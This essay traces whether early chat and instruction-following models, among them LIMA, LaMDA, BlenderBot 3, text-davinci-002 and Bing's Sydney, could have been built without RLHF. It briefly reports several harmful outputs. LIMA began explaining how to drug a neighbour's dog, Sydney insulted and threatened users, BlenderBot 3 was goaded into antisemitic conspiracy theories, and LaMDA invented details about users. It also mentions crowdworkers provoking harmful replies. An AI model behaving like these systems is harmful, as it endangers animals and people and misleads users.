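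The researchers checked whether using prompts written for InstructGPT models explained InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3. They repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for ordinary GPT-3, and the results changed little. But they compared InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 only on the prompts written for InstructGPT models.

This comparison was unfair as a contest between research teams, because neither Google's nor BigScience's researchers had access to such prompts when they chose their training data. It is much better as evidence about usefulness, because the people who later used ChatGPT were more likely to ask for an email or an explanation than to ask whether one sentence implied another. A team that wanted to build an assistant would have needed data of this kind, whatever training method it used.

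The same contractors, about 40 people, wrote the demonstrations, ranked outputs for the reward model and did most of the final evaluation. Most comparisons had only one judge, and when two labelers judged the same outputs, they agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI also hired a separate group that had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned the tastes of particular labelers.

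A shared idea of what a good answer looks like is harder to rule out. OpenAI told labelers, in borderline cases, to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. A correct one-word answer from a FLAN-tuned model could easily lose by that criterion. But labelers had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, while the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so InstructGPT won by a somewhat different standard from the one it was trained on. The ratings by Wang, Kordi and colleagues also make bias a less likely explanation for the weakness of the research datasets, since those judges had no stake in OpenAI's success.

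A less obvious weakness concerns the supervised baseline. During a training run, developers save several versions of a model, called checkpoints, and usually choose the one with the lowest loss on examples kept out of training. The baseline's loss on such examples started to rise after one pass through the demonstrations. OpenAI still trained it for 16 passes, because human ratings and the reward model's scores kept improving, and used the reward model to choose the final checkpoint.

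The baseline therefore relied partly on preference data. A team without any might have stopped training after one pass and released a worse model, so OpenAI's comparison may understate what human preferences contributed. But the advantage would not have been hard to replace, since a team could have asked a few people to rate outputs from a handful of checkpoints instead of training a reward model. OpenAI also used the reward model to choose checkpoints for the models trained on FLAN's and T0's data, so the comparison between those datasets and the demonstrations was roughly even in this respect.

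Selecting the baseline with a reward model makes RLHF's contribution look smaller than it was, while giving InstructGPT many more customer prompts makes that contribution look larger. OpenAI did not measure either effect, so the nearly even split between data and RLHF is only a rough estimate.

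## Could the missing open-ended training data have been made without preference ratings?

The missing data could probably have been made without preference ratings, at least for single requests. By mid-2023, researchers had shown that a base model could generate such data and that a small group of people could write or collect it. GPT-3 tuned on its own output came close to text-davinci-001, one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Another model, tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, beat a later OpenAI model trained with RLHF. There is less evidence for longer conversations. All these projects came after InstructGPT, and the most successful came after ChatGPT, so the researchers knew what kind of assistant to aim for.

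### Adding more research tasks

In late 2022, three large projects still used only research datasets, but more of them. Google assembled the Flan Collection, which Longpre and colleagues later analysed and released. BigScience added 30 multilingual datasets to T0's data to train BLOOMZ, and Meta combined eight existing collections to train OPT-IML. The groups defined a "task" differently, so the counts in the table are only roughly comparable.

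| Project | Tasks | Largest tuned model | Example of what improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan Collection | 1,836 | 540 billion parameters | A 3-billion-parameter T5 scored 50.3% on the MMLU exam, compared with 46.1% using the best earlier collection |
| BLOOMZ | 71 | 176 billion | Sentence completion in many languages rose from near 50%, which is guessing, to 73% and 82% on two tests |
| OPT-IML | 1,991 | 175 billion | Zero-shot MMLU score rose from 27.3% to 49.1% |

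None of these three papers asked people to rate responses to ordinary requests. Longpre and colleagues cited Google's Flan-PaLM paper, which first used their collection, as a promising sign that training on research tasks alone could make people like a model's open-ended responses better. They called it an open question how far a model could get without human demonstrations or ratings. Meta's team tested on one conversation dataset, where the largest model's ROUGE-L score rose from 15.0 to 16.3, but ROUGE-L is a poor measure of the quality of open-ended replies.

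More training on research tasks could even make a model worse at writing. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, which introduced BLOOMZ, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a smaller BLOOMZ model kept improving at classification as tuning went on, while its translation and summarization scores rose sharply and then fell. On programming problems, the largest BLOOMZ wrote 70% fewer characters than untuned BLOOM and solved 12.1% on the first attempt, compared with BLOOM's 15.5%. The researchers attributed the problem to the short answers in the training data. Preventing the model from stopping too early raised its score on one translation task by 9 points.

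Meta's team tried adding conversations to the training data and decided against it. When dialogue made up 0.5% of the data, a 30-billion-parameter model's average zero-shot score fell from 46.0 to 44.8. The largest drops were in detecting stereotypes and completing word analogies, where the model no longer kept to the required format of a single word or short phrase. Few chat users would have cared about these formatting errors. The experiment was also a poor test of what dialogue could teach, because the model was trained to predict both sides of each conversation instead of only the replies.

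### Self-Instruct: training GPT-3 on its own output

Wang, Kordi and colleagues looked for a way to get more varied data without a company's customers or a large team of writers. Their method, Self-Instruct (December 2022), had plain GPT-3 generate the training data:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked instance.
2. A program showed GPT-3 a numbered list of eight instructions under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and GPT-3 continued the list. Six of the eight came from people and two from GPT-3's earlier output.
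3. GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks and others, with 31 sorted examples in the prompt to guide it.
4. GPT-3 wrote an input, if the task needed one, and then an answer. The prompt contained worked examples from other tasks.
5. The program discarded any instruction that was too similar to an existing one (a ROUGE-L score of 70 or more), along with requests involving images, duplicates, and answers that repeated the input.
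6. The remaining tasks joined the pool and the cycle repeated. The researchers then tuned GPT-3 on the results with ordinary supervised learning.

Classification tasks needed a different order in the fourth step. When asked for sentences to check for grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly produced correct ones. The researchers therefore had it choose the label first and then write a sentence to match.

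The method used GPT-3's tendency to respond to a request, such as one for a story, with more requests like it. This tendency made GPT-3 a poor assistant but well suited to inventing instructions. It produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances, including a letter from a pet who feels that its owner has become less affectionate. Generating the data cost about $600 at OpenAI's prices, and tuning cost another $338.

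One of the researchers checked 200 instances from the data and judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The researchers thought even the flawed examples were useful because most had the right format or were partly correct.

#### How good was the result?

In the definition-only test on Super-NaturalInstructions tasks, tuning raised GPT-3's ROUGE-L score from 6.8 to 39.9, just below text-davinci-001's score and above that of GPT-3 tuned on T0's data.

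The size of the gain is a little misleading. Untuned GPT-3 scored so low partly because it kept producing irrelevant or repeated text instead of stopping. In the Super-NaturalInstructions team's earlier test, the same base model scored 45.0 when the prompt included two worked examples. Self-Instruct mostly taught GPT-3 to do from an instruction what it could already do from examples, though users still need that ability.

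The 252 user-style requests are better evidence about assistants. The two graders, who did not know which model wrote each response, rated the Self-Instruct model well above versions of GPT-3 tuned on T0's data or on Super-NaturalInstructions. When they counted responses with minor flaws as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model was only 5 percentage points behind text-davinci-001. The later text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 did better.

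These grades may have favoured Self-Instruct somewhat, because the same research group wrote the seed tasks and the test requests and judged the answers. The two graders agreed only moderately, though both found the same trends. But the gap between the Self-Instruct model and the models tuned on research data was large, and both kinds of model started from the same GPT-3 and trained on similar amounts of data.

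#### Was human feedback involved?

The GPT-3 model that generated this data had not been tuned with RLHF or any other form of human feedback. People supplied the 175 seed tasks, some examples for sorting instructions, and the filtering rules. Self-Instruct therefore shows that a group with a base model from 2020 could have made useful open-ended data without collecting any preference ratings.

The OpenAI models in the comparison are harder to classify. According to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on demonstrations and highly rated model outputs, the same general method it used for text-davinci-001. Only text-davinci-003 used a reward model and reinforcement learning. Text-davinci-002 therefore improved on text-davinci-001 while still using supervised tuning. But Wang, Kordi and colleagues point out that the newer models also had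 more data, such as code and recent customer requests, so their results don't isolate the effect of the training method.

The supervised models may also have learned from RLHF indirectly. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, one reader described asking OpenAI's Jan Leike which models had written the highly rated outputs. According to the reader, Leike replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few, if any, from base models. Some of those models could have been trained with RLHF. If so, the Self-Instruct model came close to a competitor that had a source of good answers Self-Instruct lacked.

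### Unnatural Instructions and its generator

Also in December 2022, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues described a similar method in *Unnatural Instructions* that needed even less human writing. They took 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, showed a model three at a time and had it write a fourth. This produced about 68,000 examples, and having a model rephrase the instructions raised the total to about 240,000.

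They then tuned the 11-billion-parameter T5 on 64,000 of the generated examples and compared it with a T5 tuned on the same number of examples from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model trained on generated data scored slightly lower on Super-NaturalInstructions' own tests (51.9 versus 54.0) but higher on a test of basic language abilities (42.0 versus 34.6). They tested it only on benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people would have found it a better assistant.

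Unnatural Instructions used text-davinci-002 to write its answers. People's ratings had already influenced that model, so the paper is weaker evidence than Self-Instruct about what researchers could have done without human feedback.

The group tested plain GPT-3 as a substitute for text-davinci-002, tuning T5 on 2,000 examples each time. T5 scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote both the tasks and the answers, and 44.2 when GPT-3 wrote the tasks and text-davinci-002 answered them, so a base model could invent nearly as good a set of tasks. When GPT-3 also wrote the answers, the score fell to 4.1.

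This seems to contradict Self-Instruct, where GPT-3's answers worked well. The prompt probably explains the difference. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 the task followed by "Output:", with nothing to show what a finished answer looked like. GPT-3 often gave the correct answer first and then repeated itself or digressed. In Self-Instruct, Wang, Kordi and colleagues included worked examples and cut off the text when GPT-3 began another task. Honovich and colleagues thought cleaning up the answers automatically might solve the problem but didn't try it.

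### Why Alpaca and Vicuna are weak evidence

Two better-known models, Alpaca and Vicuna, came out in March 2023. A Stanford group made Alpaca by tuning Meta's base model LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers. Another university-led group made Vicuna by tuning LLaMA on conversations, and advertised it as approaching ChatGPT's quality. Both groups used supervised learning and collected no preference ratings, so their models seem at first to show that the missing data could have been made without such ratings.

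But Alpaca and Vicuna were both trained on output from OpenAI's models. Alpaca's developers adapted Self-Instruct and generated their data with text-davinci-003, an RLHF model. Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online. Without RLHF, those answers would not have existed in the same form. The two projects show that supervised learning can cheaply reproduce the behaviour of an existing assistant.

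Wang, Kordi and colleagues kept Self-Instruct's tasks but had text-davinci-003 rewrite the answers. GPT-3 did 10% better on the user-style requests after training on the rewritten answers than after training on its own. Adding more of GPT-3's own data would probably not have closed the gap, since the benefit had almost levelled off at 16,000 instructions. The experiment doesn't show that the better answers had to come from an RLHF model, and the researchers suggested that human experts could also improve them.

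Alpaca's data did help to answer whether the base model had to be new. Databricks, a data software company, used the data to tune GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. In *Hello Dolly*, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the raw model had been extremely difficult to interact with and that tuning made it feel much more like ChatGPT. That is an impression from a short blog post, but it suggests that even a small, older base model could learn an assistant's manner.

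### Dolly 2.0: answers from employees

Databricks produced a replacement for Alpaca's data within weeks. Willison reports in *Free Dolly* that the company recruited 5,000 of its employees to help write about 15,000 requests and responses. Databricks used this dataset to tune Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter base model from EleutherAI, and released the result as Dolly 2.0 in April 2023. The dataset was about as large as the set of demonstrations OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

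According to Databricks' model card, *dolly-v2-12b* was not state of the art but followed instructions surprisingly well, unlike its base model. The card supports this with benchmark scores rather than user ratings, so Dolly is better evidence about the data than about the quality of the assistant. Dolly shows that a company without a language-model product could quickly get thousands of ordinary office workers to produce open-ended data without anyone ranking anything.

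Databricks employees wrote the answers, but the idea of what to ask them for came partly from a team that used RLHF. Databricks took its types of request, such as brainstorming and summarization, from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use* quotes the company as saying that the dataset was meant to reproduce the "magical interactivity of ChatGPT".

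### LIMA: 1,000 chosen examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, May 2023), a project led by Meta, was a stronger test. Two of its researchers, Avia Efrat and Omer Levy, had written the Turking Test in 2020, so LIMA belongs partly to the line of work that developed outside safety research. The team tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

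They took 750 of the examples from websites: 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a Reddit writing forum. Another 50 came from Super-NaturalInstructions, and the researchers wrote the last 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that were very short or very long, used the first person or referred to other answers.

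LIMA did use human preferences in one sense. It included 400 Stack Exchange answers, each the top-scoring answer to its question, with at least 10 net upvotes. The votes helped select good demonstrations, but they were not comparisons of model outputs. People had been casting them for years for reasons unrelated to AI, and any group could have used them for free.

#### The comparison with commercial models

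The researchers tested LIMA on 230 requests they had written and 70 from Reddit. Each model answered each request once. Crowdworkers saw LIMA's response beside another model's and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. The other models' responses dated from April 2023.

| Other model | How its developer tuned it | LIMA preferred or tied (%) | Other model preferred (%) |
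|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 43 | 57 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Reinforcement learning with feedback from an AI model | 46 | 54 |
| Bard (Google) | Not stated in the study | 58 | 42 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | RLHF | 65 | 35 |

LIMA's 65% against text-davinci-003 includes ties, so it isn't the kind of win rate OpenAI reported for InstructGPT. Counting each tie as half a win would put LIMA somewhere between 50% and 65%, since raters chose LIMA more often than they chose text-davinci-003. By the same method, Bard comes out slightly ahead of LIMA. With 300 requests, sampling error alone could move each figure in the table by 5 or 6 points.

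LIMA also beat a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which the researchers had trained on the full 52,000 examples. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because both started from the same LLaMA model. Training on a small set of good answers from people worked better than training on a much larger set from an RLHF model.

The comparison with text-davinci-003 is less controlled because the two systems had different base models. The test also suited LIMA. One group wrote the training requests and another wrote the test requests, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that contact between the groups gave them shared assumptions. The researchers closely examined 50 test requests and found that 43 resembled something in the training data. LIMA's answers met the requirements of 44 of the 50 (88%). The researchers then added 13 more to the seven requests that were unlike anything in the training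 data, and LIMA met the requirements of 80% of those 20, a small drop given the size of the samples.

#### Could it hold a conversation?

LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations. The researchers then held ten conversations with the tuned model, and in six of them it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. Across all ten, 15 of its 42 responses failed.

They then added 30 conversations to the training data, writing ten and adapting 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange. After training LLaMA again on the 1,030 examples, they repeated the test conversations with the same opening prompts. Only one of 46 responses failed, and the share they rated excellent rose from 45% to 76%. Ten test conversations are too few to establish how reliable the model was, and the people testing it had also built it. Even so, such a large change from 30 examples suggests that a small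 amount of added data could have corrected the lack of conversation in earlier supervised data.

Reliability was a harder problem. Zhou and colleagues say LIMA was less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile request could produce a weak response. They included only 13 training examples of how to handle harmful requests. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test requests, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without leaving signs, LIMA recommended a medicine and began to explain how to give it. A company would have needed to do much more safety work before releasing it to the public.

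### Does tuning mainly teach a style?

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. Pretraining text includes patient explanations, sarcastic forum replies and lists of exam questions, and a base model can continue any of them. If the hypothesis is right, a modest number of consistent examples should be enough to make the model respond with patient explanations.

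The 30 conversations fit this idea well, as do the team's experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. However, ChatGPT gave those grades, so they partly reflect its RLHF training.

Later researchers found the hypothesis too vague to test. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that its supporters had relied on different evidence. Some had shown that a base model needs few examples to adapt, others that only a few parameters need to change, and others that carefully controlling the model's output can work without training. The paper proposes a stricter definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length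 of the shortest program that produces it.

The same paper describes the main objection, from Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 and Lambert in 2025. They argued that if a model already had the abilities, a little tuning should bring it to its best performance. They found many tasks on which models kept improving with much more training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes a way to isolate the superficial part of what a model learns in tuning and add only that part to the base model. The researchers compared this model with the fully tuned one on mathematics, safety, toxicity and truthfulness. The superficial part accounted for a significant portion of the effect of tuning, especially on safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

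An early chat assistant only needed to recognize a request, answer in a suitable form and stop, so it could have worked even if the strong version of the hypothesis is false. Both Self-Instruct and LIMA indicate that these habits take little training. Teaching a model to solve harder problems may take far more, but ChatGPT's first competitors would not have needed that. A superficial habit isn't necessarily reliable, as LIMA's answer about the dog shows.

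The hypothesis also limits what LIMA can show about earlier years. If tuning mostly brings out what is already in the base model, a good result with a 2023 base model doesn't mean the same 1,000 examples would have worked as well on GPT-3.

### What LIMA's developers had that a 2021 team lacked

LIMA's base model, LLaMA, dates from 2023 and probably explains part of LIMA's success. Dolly 2.0 had 15 times as many human-written examples as LIMA but started from a much smaller model, and its developer did not consider it state of the art. Nobody compared the two directly, and their data differed in quality as well as quantity. Self-Instruct is a better guide to what an older base model could do, because it used GPT-3. Its results were close to those of text-davinci-001 rather than text-davinci-003.

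LIMA's developers had also seen ChatGPT. They aimed to match the performance of such products and wrote their answers in the voice of an AI assistant, often acknowledging the question before answering. They found in early trials that a consistent format generally helped. A team in 2021 could have found the same Stack Exchange answers and wikiHow articles, but it would have had less reason to choose them over another hundred research datasets.

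That advantage came from seeing a successful assistant, but the idea could also have come without RLHF. Customers were typing requests into plain GPT-3 from June 2020, months before OpenAI offered them an instruction-following model. OpenAI's staff could have seen from those requests that people wanted help with writing and ideas, even without ever training a reward model.

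## Which chat systems of 2021 and 2022 did without RLHF?

At least three did: Google's LaMDA, Meta's BlenderBot 3 and OpenAI's text-davinci-002. Their developers tuned them by supervised learning, without reinforcement learning, though all three teams still used human feedback in the form of people's judgments of model outputs. Character.AI, a startup that opened its chatbots to the public in 2022, disclosed too little about their training to show whether it used RLHF. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, often called Sydney, came out later, in February 2023, but people have argued about it more than the others because it behaved erratically and may have had no RLHF.

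| System | Who could use it | Tuning | How people's judgments entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google, shown in May 2021) | Google staff, then a small public trial | Supervised | Ratings trained classifiers, which chose replies and training data |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI, 2022) | API customers | Supervised | Ratings selected model outputs to train on |
| BlenderBot 3 (Meta, August 2022) | Adults in the United States | Supervised | Crowdworkers' corrections became training targets |
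| Character.AI (September 2022) | The public | Not documented | Not documented |
| Bing chat (Microsoft, February 2023) | People on a waiting list | At least partly supervised | Unclear |

### LaMDA

Google showed LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021 and published the details in January 2022. LaMDA started from the same base model as FLAN, but its developers tuned it for conversation instead of research tasks. They wanted it to give good, safe replies and make factual claims that a reader could trace to a source.

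Thoppilan and colleagues defined a good reply as sensible, specific and interesting. Sensibleness alone was too easy to achieve. They mention a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and scores 70% on sensibleness.

Crowdworkers supplied the tuning data by talking to LaMDA. They discussed whatever they liked in 6,400 conversations of 14 to 30 turns, and five other workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Another 8,000 conversations covered safety, and in some of them workers tried to provoke harmful replies. In another 4,000 conversations, workers looked up LaMDA's factual claims and rewrote its replies to match what they found. The rewritten replies were demonstrations, while the other two sets consisted of ratings.

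#### How ratings replaced reinforcement learning

The team trained LaMDA to predict the ratings as well as to write replies. Each rating example contained a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality such as "sensible", and the raters' verdict as a 1 or 0, and the loss covered only the verdict. The tuned model could then estimate how likely raters were to approve of a reply it had just written.

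To answer a user, LaMDA generates several candidate replies and discards any whose predicted safety is too low. It ranks the rest by

$$\text{score} = 3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Suppose a user says "I love Eurovision" and one candidate reply is "Me too". With invented probabilities of 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05, that reply scores 3.0. "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" might get 0.85, 0.90 and 0.30, for a score of 3.75. LaMDA would choose the second reply even though it is slightly less likely to make sense.

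These classifiers score replies, much as a reward model does. RLHF, though, uses the scores to train the model that writes the replies, so that it produces better ones. Choosing among finished replies can't help when all the candidates are bad, and it requires generating several replies for each one the user sees.

The ratings did affect LaMDA's responses in one way. Its developers ran the classifiers over 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the 800,000 that scored well, and fine-tuned the model on those. This was still supervised learning, but classifiers trained on human ratings had selected the text.

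#### Looking things up

LaMDA also learned to check its claims with a search system, a calculator and a translator. It first drafts a reply, then either sends a query to these tools or answers the user. After getting a result, it can send another query or revise the draft.

In one conversation, a Google researcher asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. LaMDA's draft reply said she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, which is implausible because her first solo exhibitions came after his career had ended. LaMDA searched for the two names twice and found nothing to support the claim. Its final reply instead mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement and linked to a gallery's website.

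#### How much the tuning helped

Tuning improved LaMDA on every measure at all three sizes tested, from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters. The largest tuned model gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time. Thoppilan and colleagues estimated that an untuned model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match that. Tuning also improved safety considerably, while making the base model larger helped little. Known sources supported 73.2% of LaMDA's replies that made claims about the outside world.

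Two role-playing tests give the clearest comparison with the base model. Both models received the same few opening lines, which cast them either as Mount Everest teaching facts about itself or as a music recommender. Crowdworkers then talked to the models, and other workers judged the replies.

| Role | Helpful replies, base model (%) | Helpful replies, LaMDA (%) | Replies in character, base model (%) | Replies in character, LaMDA (%) |
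|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Everest | 18 | 65 | 85 | 91 |
| Music recommender | 31 | 57 | 84 | 89 |

The base model could already play a role, but it was not very helpful. When it played Everest and someone asked how tall it was, it replied that the person was probably not worthy of such information yet, while LaMDA gave the height. The test covered only about 600 replies across the four versions, but the differences in helpfulness are too large to be due to chance.

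LaMDA's tuning data was also small, at less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. Google had therefore shown by January 2022 that supervised tuning on ratings and corrections could turn a base model into a fairly good chat system.

These tests don't show that LaMDA was a good general assistant. In the quality test, LaMDA wrote the next reply in conversations of at most three turns, so the test couldn't reveal problems that develop over a long exchange. The crowdworkers who provided the training data mostly chatted or asked for information, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted something written. FLAN, by contrast, was trained on tasks but not conversation. Google built both models from the same base, with overlapping teams, and could have combined their training data.

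#### Why Google didn't release it

LaMDA still had faults that would have mattered in a product. About 30% of the Everest model's replies contained facts that raters couldn't trace to a known source. The music recommender gave a broken link in about 7% of its replies. LaMDA sometimes promised to answer a question later, tried to end a conversation early or invented details about the user. Thoppilan and colleagues also warned of a "long tail" of inappropriate replies that their tuning had not addressed. They called their work a recipe that Google could eventually follow to make production-ready versions for particular uses.

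Bad outputs were therefore one obstacle to release, but Google's tolerance for them also mattered. In August 2022 the company let a small number of people try LaMDA in an app that limited them to a few set activities. That December, after ChatGPT's release, Google managers told employees that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a small startup's. In March 2023 Google opened Bard, a public chatbot that at first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. The model may have improved in the meantime, but competition had also given Google more reason not to wait.

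Thoppilan and colleagues wrote that their safety work on LaMDA could be understood, at a high level, as a process for aligning AI with human values. But they derived their safety objectives from Google's own AI principles, and Google had shown the model eight months before OpenAI announced InstructGPT.

### Character.AI

Two of LaMDA's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had left Google by the time the paper came out. They founded Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, more than two months before ChatGPT. Users could talk to invented characters or imitations of famous people, and create characters of their own.

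Character.AI trained its own models but published no technical account of how it tuned the first ones. It may have used methods like LaMDA's, since some of the same people built both, but that is a guess. It therefore can't serve as an example of a chatbot built either with or without RLHF.

The service is better evidence about public release. A startup with experience of LaMDA let anyone try its chatbot, even though the characters made things up. It warned users on the site that everything the characters said was invented. This was an easier standard to meet than a search company's, because people expect a fictional character to be unreliable and may enjoy it more for being odd. The launch showed that a company could release an imperfect model to the public despite the risk of embarrassment, but a character for entertainment is a different product from an assistant that people trust for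 facts.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta was also willing to release a flawed chatbot. In August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States, as a research project to collect conversations for further training. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a 175-billion-parameter model based on OPT-175B, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3.

Its developers tuned it on about 20 public datasets. Some contained questions and answers, and others conversations in which crowdworkers played assigned personalities, showed empathy or discussed a topic after searching for it. The model learned to produce each reply in steps, in which it decided whether to search the web, wrote the query, picked out a relevant passage, retrieved its notes on the user, and then wrote the reply. It also learned to save new notes, such as that the user has a black cat.

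#### Feedback without reinforcement learning

Meta's team compared several ways of learning from human feedback on a chatbot. Crowdworkers talked to the chatbot, marked its replies as good or bad, explained what was wrong, and supplied better search queries, source passages or final replies. The team then used each kind of feedback to improve SeeKeR, a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the share of replies that people judged good.

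| Model and feedback | Good replies (%) |
|---|---|
| SeeKeR, no feedback | 49.3 |
| Written comments on what was wrong | 51.3 |
| Better final replies to imitate | 52.2 |
| Good-or-bad marks, used to rank candidate replies | 53.7 |
| Good-or-bad marks, used to steer each word | 55.5 |
| Corrections to individual steps | 56.7 |
| Corrections to steps, plus marks used to steer each word | 59.1 |

The corrections to individual steps are a kind of demonstration, and they helped more than any other single type of feedback. Labels of good or bad improved the results further. The researchers used these labels without reinforcement learning, by training a classifier alongside the language model to lower the probability of words that led towards bad replies.

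The version Meta released had been trained on the corrections but not yet on the marks. People judged 64.8% of its replies good, compared with 43.0% for OPT-175B with worked examples in its prompt. Even SeeKeR with no feedback did better than the untuned OPT-175B, which was 58 times larger. Supervised training on conversations had evidently improved these models a good deal.

#### What held it back

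By the same measure, though, about a third of BlenderBot 3's replies were not good. Since Meta had already opened it to the public, this suggests that the model's quality was the main obstacle to wide use. BlenderBot 3 had also learned mostly from small talk and factual questions, so its training included little of the writing and brainstorming that OpenAI's customers wanted.

BlenderBot 3's safety system could also make conversations worse, because the chatbot changed the subject whenever a separate classifier flagged the user's message or the proposed reply as unsafe. Shuster and colleagues chose this over building safer behaviour into the model because their tests suggested that it was safer and kept the chatbot engaging. But within days of the launch, journalists and users had got the chatbot to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election.

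BlenderBot 3 came out after InstructGPT, which its developers cite, so it provides little evidence of what Meta would have done if OpenAI had not published InstructGPT. It also doesn't show the limits of supervised tuning, because Meta's OPT-175B was a different base model from OpenAI's, and nobody tuned it on demonstrations as broad as OpenAI's and released the result to the same public.

### text-davinci-002

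OpenAI's text-davinci-002 is in some ways the best example of a useful supervised model, because customers were paying to use it through the API in 2022, months before ChatGPT. Many people assumed that OpenAI had trained it with RLHF. One of them wrote a widely read post blaming RLHF for the model's nearly identical answers each time it was asked certain open-ended questions. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the claim that the model had been trained with RLHF.

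OpenAI answered the question in its index of models for researchers. According to a commenter on that post, OpenAI called the method "FeedME" there. FeedME was the same supervised training on demonstrations and top-rated model outputs that OpenAI had used for text-davinci-001.

Training on highly rated model outputs makes text-davinci-002 a less clear example of a system built without RLHF. Suppose a model answers a request ten times and a labeler gives one answer the top score. Training on that answer makes similar ones more likely, so the model's average answer improves without anyone writing a better one. The labeler's judgment partly serves the same purpose as it would in RLHF. But the other nine answers are left out of the training data, so the model can't learn from their ratings that one was mediocre and another was offensive.

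The secondhand account from OpenAI's Jan Leike leaves open whether some of the models that wrote the selected answers had been through RLHF. If they had, text-davinci-002 may have partly imitated the results of reinforcement learning. A company without RLHF could still have collected outputs from a supervised model and kept the best, but it might have needed more attempts to get as many good answers, and its best answers might have been worse.

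Text-davinci-002 is good evidence that a company could sell a capable instruction-following model whose own training involved no reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had developed RLHF, and no evidence about what would have happened without human ratings.

OpenAI sold access to text-davinci-002 through its API, so neither poor quality nor bad outputs prevented a commercial release. The model lacked a free public chat website and training aimed at conversation. OpenAI could have built the website at any time. It is harder to judge how well the model would have performed there, because API customers chose their own uses, wrote their own prompts and could filter what their users saw.

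### Sydney

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to people on a waiting list in February 2023. The company had called it Sydney during development, and it sometimes used the name. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), a LessWrong post, collected conversations in which the chatbot insulted and threatened users or insisted that they were wrong about plain facts. People also noticed that it would get stuck repeating a phrase with small variations. The post expressed surprise at how poor the fine-tuning seemed, since many of the failures looked new or worse than ChatGPT's.

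After a week, Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It said this happened because long conversations could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, added that the model could lose track of who had said what. It then predicted what the user would write next instead of replying, much as GPT-3 had often continued a text instead of answering it.

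#### Did it have RLHF?

In a comment on the LessWrong post, the writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Sydney was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had hurriedly tuned on sample conversations, without RLHF. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was a version of GPT-4. Branwen took this as confirming his whole theory, but it did not show how the model had been tuned.

The rest of the evidence is circumstantial. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's engineering work on responsible AI, gave a long public account of how the company had prepared the model. She described fine-tuning it with OpenAI, simulating thousands of harmful conversations and classifying the results, but never mentioned reinforcement learning. However, "fine-tuning" can include RLHF, and she might have left it out of a presentation for the public. In March 2023, Parakhin wrote that Bing's new conversation modes used "differently fine-tuned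 and RLHFed models". Microsoft was therefore using RLHF by then, but it is unclear whether it had done so in February.

A later report is consistent with Branwen's theory but doesn't prove it. According to Digital Trends, the Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses before the launch. OpenAI was concerned that the model needed more training, which could have meant RLHF, more supervised tuning or both.

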